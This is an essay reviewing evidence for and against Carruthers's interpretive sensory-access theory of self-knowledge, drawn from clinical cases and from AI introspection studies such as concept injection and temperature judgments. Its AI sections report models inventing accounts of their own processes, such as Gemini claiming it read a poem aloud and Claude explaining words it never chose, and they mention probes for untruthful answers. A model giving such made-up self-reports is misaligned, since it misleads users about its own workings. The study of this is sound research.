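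The main measure was metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well they do the task. A score of 1 means their confidence is about as informative as expected from their performance. When asked about their confidence, the autistic participants scored 0.51 on average and the others 1.45, although both groups were equally good at telling the patches apart. In the gambling version, the autistic group scored 1.04 and the others 0.60, but this difference was not reliable.

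Nicholson and colleagues conclude that gambling well requires only a sense of how the task is going, not a thought about one's own mind. This matters for ISA because monkeys can also gamble well, and some researchers infer from this that monkeys know when they are uncertain, even though they seem unable to tell what other monkeys believe. The earlier *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in autism with a different task. Autistic participants did worse than others when they had to report their uncertainty, but not when they only had to act on it.

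Autistic people might have two unrelated difficulties, one in understanding their own minds and one in understanding other people's. To test this, Nicholson and colleagues tried to interfere with mindreading in adults without autism. Some did the confidence task on its own. Others did it while listening to recorded phrases such as "That's not what I was told" and choosing a word for the speaker's state of mind, in this case "uneasy" or "provoked". In a further experiment, two more groups only had to say whether the speaker was male or female. One heard the original phrases, and the other heard them in a flat voice with the words in reverse order.

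| What participants did during the confidence task | Metacognitive efficiency | Accuracy of confidence before adjusting for performance (meta-d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Judged the speaker's state of mind | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| Judged the speaker's sex, original phrases | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Judged the speaker's sex, reversed phrases | 1.73 | 1.43 |

Efficiency fell almost to zero when people had to judge the speaker's state of mind, and neither of the other tasks lowered it significantly. But efficiency is a ratio, which can become extreme for anyone who does badly at telling the patches apart, and scores in the mindreading group varied enormously. The unadjusted scores are less favourable to ISA. Judging the speaker's sex from the original phrases lowered them as much as judging the speaker's state of mind did, although the groups were about equally good at telling the patches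 apart. Perhaps people cannot help picking up feelings from an expressive voice, which is why the researchers added the reversed phrases. But expressive speech may simply be distracting.

Nicholson and colleagues accept that the mindreading task may have been harder than the others, and that autistic people's difficulty with other minds could result from a difficulty with their own, the reverse of what Carruthers believes. The autism results remain some of the best evidence for ISA because its main rivals predicted something else. However, the results concern only how confident people are in what they have just seen, and someone could be bad at judging that and still know what they want or believe.

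### Schizophrenia and the question of whose thought it is

Some people with schizophrenia feel that somebody else is controlling their movements or thoughts. Nichols and Stich argued that these patients have lost some self-knowledge but can still understand others. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers attributes these experiences to a fault in a mechanism that compares the expected result of a real or imagined movement with the actual result. This mechanism does not represent mental states, so it can fail while the mindreading faculty works normally. Carruthers explains alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, similarly. He may be right about both conditions, but these explanations make ISA harder to test. If he can attribute any mismatch between self-knowledge and knowledge of others to faulty input, evidence from illness can support ISA but can hardly count against it.

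Fuller raised a different problem in the 2011 forum. People sometimes mistake whose mind they are reading. You might hear a woman complain that she needs food, mistake her for your friend, and conclude that your friend is hungry. But people don't seem to make this mistake about themselves, by thinking they believe they are hungry and then discovering that the belief was someone else's. Fuller thought this was a reason to suspect that people use one faculty to know their own minds and another to know other people's.

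Carruthers agrees that people can't be wrong about whose experience it is when they see, hear or imagine something, because other people's experiences never reach the mindreading faculty in the same way. He thinks they can be wrong about whose attitude they are identifying, but rarely are, since they nearly always know whose behaviour they are interpreting. His example is thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia in which people experience some of their thoughts as someone else's. A man might correctly believe that someone is urging him to kill his mother, but think it is Oprah when he is hearing his own inner speech. Carruthers adds that people with schizophrenia often have trouble understanding others too.

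The example shows that people can fail to recognise their own thoughts, but Fuller was asking whether they can mistake someone else's thought for their own. ISA implies that this can also happen. Someone might mistake another person's voice on a recording for their own and conclude that they had been annoyed that day. But a believer in introspection could accept this case, because recognising a voice on a recording doesn't involve introspection. To settle the matter, Carruthers would need a case in which someone makes this mistake about a thought they seem to be having now.

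### A patient with two disobedient hands

Peters (2014) is sympathetic to ISA, but in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* he describes a patient who seems to be a counterexample to it. People with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that performs complex actions they don't intend. During a family dinner, one woman's left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and later grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. These patients know the hand is theirs but deny intending what it did. People with utilization behaviour also act inappropriately in response to objects around them, for example by brushing their teeth in a doctor's office because a toothbrush is in front of them, but they see nothing odd in this and don't regard the action as unintended.

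If people learn their intentions by interpreting their behaviour, we need to explain why patients are troubled by an anarchic hand but not by utilization behaviour. Peters suggests that the mindreading faculty works normally in patients with an anarchic hand, who rightly see that the movements don't fit with anything they want. In utilization behaviour, he thinks, the faculty is probably damaged. Those patients tend to give strangely impersonal explanations, such as "I thought you wanted me to do that". But one patient was troubled by his anarchic left hand and not by the utilization behaviour in his right hand, and his mindreading faculty can hardly have been both intact and damaged.

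Rimkevičius concedes that this case is difficult for ISA but argues that it is just as difficult for the rival theories. If a separate introspective faculty had failed, the patient should have been wrong about both hands. He also warns against relying on a single patient.

Carruthers could also say that the patient's mindreading faculty was intact but received different information about each hand. Perhaps movements of the left hand came with a feeling that something was wrong, and movements of the right hand did not. Peters considers this explanation for the two disorders in general and finds it less plausible, because of signs that utilization behaviour involves damage to the mindreading faculty. Those signs come from other patients, so the explanation could still be right about this man, although nobody has shown that his hands gave him different feelings.

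### Lying still with eyes closed

Georges Rey's main argument against Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory concerns people who have almost no outward evidence about themselves. He imagines lying awake in bed with an ache in his leg, a jingle in his head and images of Paris in his mind, when he suddenly remembers a minor encounter with a neighbour. He knows that he resents her. He could be wrong, but he thinks he would be wrong much more often if he had to infer his resentment from such images and sensations.

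Carruthers replied that someone lying in bed can interpret their own inner speech as easily as a friend's voice on the telephone, and that they can also use their mental images and feelings as evidence.

Rey answered that this might explain how he knows what he is thinking about, but not how he knows his attitude to it. The same image of the neighbour could accompany resentment of what she said, guilt or shame about what he said, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary between their properties. He also doubted that the principles we use to understand other people apply here. We explain other people's actions by their goals, but the images that come to mind during a sleepless night usually have no purpose. People also don't learn that they are afraid by hearing themselves say "I'm frightened".

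In his second reply, Carruthers questioned whether people are especially reliable in such cases. Rey had pointed out that people sometimes act on these thoughts later, for example by paying a bill they had felt guilty about neglecting. Carruthers thought a few examples prove little, since we forget most of what goes through our minds while resting. He added that drifting thoughts may well have purposes we are not aware of.

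Carruthers also describes several clues that could reveal which emotion a person is feeling. He puts little weight on gut feelings, because people are poor at telling them apart and it isn't clear that each emotion has its own. But even a fleeting emotion slightly changes the facial muscles, and people may be able to feel this. An image can also include a concept such as "wrong" or "threatening". If Rey's image presents the neighbour's remark as wrong, Rey can tell almost immediately that he resents it.

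This last suggestion is the most promising, since it could distinguish resentment from guilt by whose remark seems wrong. Distinguishing guilt from shame would be harder. The suggestion also brings Carruthers close to Rey's idea of mental tags, except that Carruthers makes the label part of an image that the brain broadcasts. But neither has shown that people have the labels Carruthers needs. Resentment is a relatively easy case for Carruthers, because it involves feeling. A better test would be a plain judgment or decision that came without feelings, words or images.

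### Thoughts without words or images

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives participants a beeper that goes off at unpredictable times and asks them to describe what was in their experience just before the beep. Some report "unsymbolised thinking", in which they were thinking something definite without words, images or any other symbols. If they are right, they know about thoughts for which they had no sensory evidence.

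Carruthers thinks the participants who reported unsymbolised thinking to Hurlburt probably did have sensory evidence but failed to report it. As Rimkevičius explains, words or images may have come slightly before or after the moment Hurlburt asks about. They may also have been so brief that people forgot them, especially with a beep interrupting. Carruthers adds that some participants never report unsymbolised thinking, others rarely do, and some later take their reports back. Philosophers and psychologists, who have far more practice describing their experience, also disagree about whether thoughts have a distinctive feel.

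These are good reasons for caution, but Carruthers's reply is slightly awkward for him. He holds that people have non-interpretive access to their own imagery, yet he has to say here that they often miss it or forget it within seconds. That is possible, since having access to something doesn't guarantee remembering it. The participants may also have worked out what they were thinking from what they were doing at the time, without realising that they were guessing. But Hurlburt's reports are unlikely to settle the matter, because Carruthers can always suppose that a participant had an image and forgot it.

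Hurlburt's method also bears on Rey's argument. If people resting in bed rely on something other than sensory evidence, one might expect them to report fewer words and images. In 2015, Hurlburt and colleagues sampled the experience of people resting in a brain scanner, and Rimkevičius notes that they had no fewer sensory cues than usual. The sample was very small, though, and the result doesn't show that the cues were enough for people to identify their attitudes.

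### How accurate people are about themselves

Carruthers leaves open whether people know themselves better than they know others. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) addresses a closely related question. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent or films to watch, and then described how they had made their choices. The researchers used computational models to work out from the choices how people had decided, and compared the results with these descriptions.

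Morris and colleagues found that people often know how they made choices such as which flat to rent, and they take the fact that people know this better than informed observers do as evidence for introspection. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, had no idea that the position of the stockings affected their choice. But the two tasks are very different. Someone choosing a flat expects rent and location to matter and can notice herself comparing them, while hardly anyone would think of position as a reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

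ISA can accommodate these results. A person choosing a flat may tell herself that one is too far from work, picture the journey, and feel her enthusiasm fade. An observer has none of this evidence, even if they know a lot about the options and what she chose. She could therefore do better than the observer by using the same faculty to interpret richer evidence. But Carruthers cannot count the results as support, because his theory would also have been consistent with people doing no better than observers.

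A more telling experiment would change the evidence available to the chooser or to observers. Researchers could ask people to repeat a meaningless phrase while choosing, which makes inner speech difficult, or give observers a recording of the chooser thinking aloud. If ISA is right, either change should reduce the chooser's advantage, provided it doesn't also change how she chooses. If she kept her full advantage however much of this evidence researchers took from her or gave to observers, that would be a good reason to think she has some other way of knowing her own mind.

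## Tests of self-report in AI language models

Carruthers does not seem to have applied his interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory to AI, but others have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares his account to a language model trained to put internal activity into words. The training starts from another model's summaries of what that activity might mean. The analogy is loose because the trained model interprets the internal state itself, whereas Carruthers thinks the mindreading faculty never receives a person's judgments and decisions directly.

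An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the text so far. When it describes itself, it may therefore be drawing conclusions from its own text, as an outsider could. But while computing each token, it also produces many numbers, called activations, which it can reuse for later tokens. Its design doesn't limit it to its own text in the way that Carruthers thinks the brain limits the mindreading faculty to sensory evidence. His argument from architecture therefore doesn't carry over to language models, and experiments are needed to find out whether they use their activations when they describe themselves.

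Language models make up some of what they say about themselves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan think it was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work.

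### Judging temperature from text

Their second example is harder to classify. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, noted that the sentence was simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

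Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection. Under their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They chose this definition partly because it fits theories that people understand themselves in the same way they understand others. If ISA is true, people who correctly report their own beliefs are introspecting in this sense, although Carruthers would say they are interpreting themselves.

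Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report that she has a fever. The fever helped cause her report, but she hasn't introspected. They propose that an AI system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

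They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether its temperature was high or low. All four nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

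This shows that the models were judging the style of a sentence. But temperature is a poor test of whether models can draw on anything beyond their text, because it only affects the last step, when the system uses the network's output to choose a token. The text may be a model's only evidence of the temperature, so a model could fail this test and still have access to states that the network itself computes.

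The stricter definition also doesn't require non-interpretive access to one's own thoughts, which is what Carruthers and his critics disagree about. A woman who interprets her own inner speech could satisfy it, because only she can hear that speech and so she might know her thoughts more reliably than anyone else. Some newer models write out their reasoning in text that users don't see, which Comșa and Shanahan compare to an inner monologue. A model could use that text to describe itself more reliably than its users could, but it would lose this advantage if they could read the text too.

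### Injecting a concept

A better test changes a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with concept injection. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested nine of the company's Claude models. The main experiment went as follows:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a pattern that stands for bread.
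2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. While the model was processing the question and answering, he added the pattern to its activations at one layer, which is one stage of the calculation.
4. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

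The model must report the thought before it writes about the concept, because an injected pattern also makes it more likely to write about that concept. If it had already written about bread, it could infer from its own text that something had happened.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, and injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. Claude Opus 4 also did well, and the other seven models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, did worse. Failures were often odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and said the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could check only that the model had detected something and named it correctly. A model's further claim that the thought felt intrusive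 may have been made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the photograph swaps in the choice blindness studies. The model read a sentence and said what word came to mind. Lindsey then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked if it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect.

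These conversations contained the same sentence and the same word whether or not Lindsey had injected anything, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. People in the choice blindness experiments usually missed the swap, whereas Opus 4.1 usually caught it unless Lindsey had also interfered with its activations. But when it accepted the wrong word, it explained a choice it had never made, as people do.

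### Noticing something without knowing what

In Lindsey's main experiment, a model had to both notice an injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined these two abilities separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and excluded incoherent answers.

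| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought (best layer) | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (best layer) | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and right ones often came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model reported a thought about as often as before, but it mentioned the right word much less often if the injection had been at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. On this view,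 the models name the right concept only when the continuing injection makes them more likely to say the word.

Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) suggest that models do detect the content. They found that information about the concept remains in a model's stored calculations after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may make a word more likely without the model recognising the information as injected.

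Another experiment replaced the model's first reply, "Ok", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model ever reported an injected thought, though a model that answered by reading its own text might have taken the stray word as a sign of one. With an injection, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. So the models seem to notice injections by some internal means but to use the text when they guess what was injected.

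Neither pure self-interpretation nor full access fits these results. A model limited to its own text could not have told trials with an injection from trials without one before it wrote anything revealing, and a model with full access to the injected concept would be unlikely to keep guessing "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to people as Nisbett and Wilson describe them, who notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. The comparison fits the guessing better than the noticing, since the shoppers who chose between identical stockings didn't notice that position had influenced them.

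A closer human parallel might be a vague feeling that something is wrong. Carruthers allows that people can know of some feelings without interpreting themselves, though they may need self-interpretation to say what a feeling is about. Both ISA and its dual-method rivals could therefore accept a mind that worked like these models.

Another possibility is that the models detected much less than it seems. In one control, Lederman and Mahowald showed a model a conversation with another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. The conversation contained no evidence either way. When the researchers injected a concept into the answering model, at many layers it answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. Injection at these layers may simply make the model answer yes to questions of this kind.

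At other layers, the models said yes more often about themselves. But even at one of these layers, a strong injection made Qwen claim in 29 per cent of trials that it could feel its hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either claim. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between a model's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this when they found that longer questions about the model itself also made it report injected thoughts less often. Much of the gap may have been due to the length of the question rather than whom it was about.

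Concept injection also does not address ISA's central question, because injecting a pattern for "bread" into a model does not make it believe or want anything about bread. Lindsey suggests that later experiments could inject whole statements or preferences, which would be much closer to the attitudes Carruthers writes about.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Felix Binder and colleagues argued in 2024 that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model did this better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. Lindsey reports that Siyuan Song and colleagues argue that models generally predict similar models better. Every model is most similar to itself, so it would have an advantage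 in predicting its own behaviour even without privileged access.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in models with no special training for the task. They tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its answer to a question, such as the fifth, without first writing the answer. On average, models did better on questions about themselves than other models did on the same questions, a difference that chance alone would produce about 2 per cent of the time. But similarity could also explain this advantage.

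Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when asked to choose at once. They conclude that models have access to their own long-term behaviour. Inside a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest led to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model was thinking about the dilemma and not about itself. Byrne thinks people find out what they believe in much the same way, by considering the world.

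A self-report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, to report on parts of their own activity, such as how active a single artificial neuron was. The models became very accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers changed a neuron's activity directly, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to use other signals that usually accompany the neuron's activity. Training them on altered values as well fixed most of the problem, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

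A person who is nearly always right about what she wants may, too, be relying on clues that usually go with wanting it, as ISA would predict. To test this, researchers would have to change what she wants without changing the clues, which is far harder to do in a person than in a language model.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states, which is a different ability from reporting them. The researchers had two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models repeat one sentence for 50 turns and gave each repetition a score. The score depended on the model's activations, for example how positive they were, but the researchers didn't tell the models this. A model could therefore raise its score only by changing its internal state. Some models improved slightly in some conditions, but none did so reliably.

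None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models might do better, since the two that performed best in Lindsey's tests were also the most capable he tried. But among his other models, the more capable ones did not consistently do better.

### Claims about consciousness

ISA gives no reason to either dismiss or accept a language model's claim that it is conscious. It casts doubt on people's reports of their judgments and decisions, but not on their reports of what they see, hear and imagine. That exemption depends on the brain broadcasting sensory information, and language models may have nothing comparable.

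A better reason for doubt is that models learn to write from human text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum post, points out that for most of its training, a model learns to predict what people wrote. Its own inner life doesn't help it predict how a stranger will continue a comment that begins "When I look inward, I", and nothing in the task makes "I" refer to the model. A model could therefore learn to describe experience convincingly without having any, and any experiences it did have might never affect what it writes. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider the objection that training data offer no direct route to self-knowledge, but argue that models may still introspect and could even be better at it than people.

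Training can also lead a model to deny that it is conscious. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) put about 50 questions about consciousness to Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models answered that humans are conscious but that they are not. Kaiser and Enderby then used classifiers trained to detect, from a model's activations, whether it treats an answer as true, and found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

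Berg and colleagues reported in 2025 that asking GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own processing often led them to claim that they had experiences. In a Llama model, suppressing activity linked to deception or role-play made such claims more common.

Kaiser and Enderby seem to overstate their results when they treat them as evidence that these models are not sentient. At most, the classifiers show that the models don't internally treat the opposite answer as true, and a model could have learned from its training to treat "I am not conscious" as true whether or not it is conscious. Claims of experience can be unreliable too. Lederman and Mahowald got Qwen to claim that it felt its hands by injecting unrelated concepts.

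### Mistaking whose state it is

In *Missing the Subject*, an undated paper in the PhilSci Archive, Zakharova argues more generally that language models do not introspect. Many philosophers think that someone who introspects cannot make the mistake Fuller described, of taking another's mental state for their own. Zakharova argues that models can make this mistake, since a model that judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote could do the same with a sentence another model wrote. She also argues that a model has no lasting self to introspect, because only the record of a conversation connects one reply to the next.

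Carruthers thinks that people can make this mistake about their attitudes too, though they rarely do. If he is right, the possibility of such mistakes does not distinguish models from people. Zakharova could accept this and conclude that people don't introspect their attitudes either, which is close to what Carruthers believes. But she also answers his main example, thought insertion. Following the philosopher Léa Salje, she points out that patients with thought insertion make the opposite mistake, because they fail to recognise a thought as their own.

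Her argument works well against the temperature example, where the evidence is text that anyone could have written. It is less effective against concept injection, because the activations that a model uses are always its own. Qwen, with a concept injected into its own activations, said that another model had an injected thought. It may have attributed its own state to the other model, as patients with thought insertion attribute their own thoughts to someone else, or the injection may just have made it more likely to say yes.
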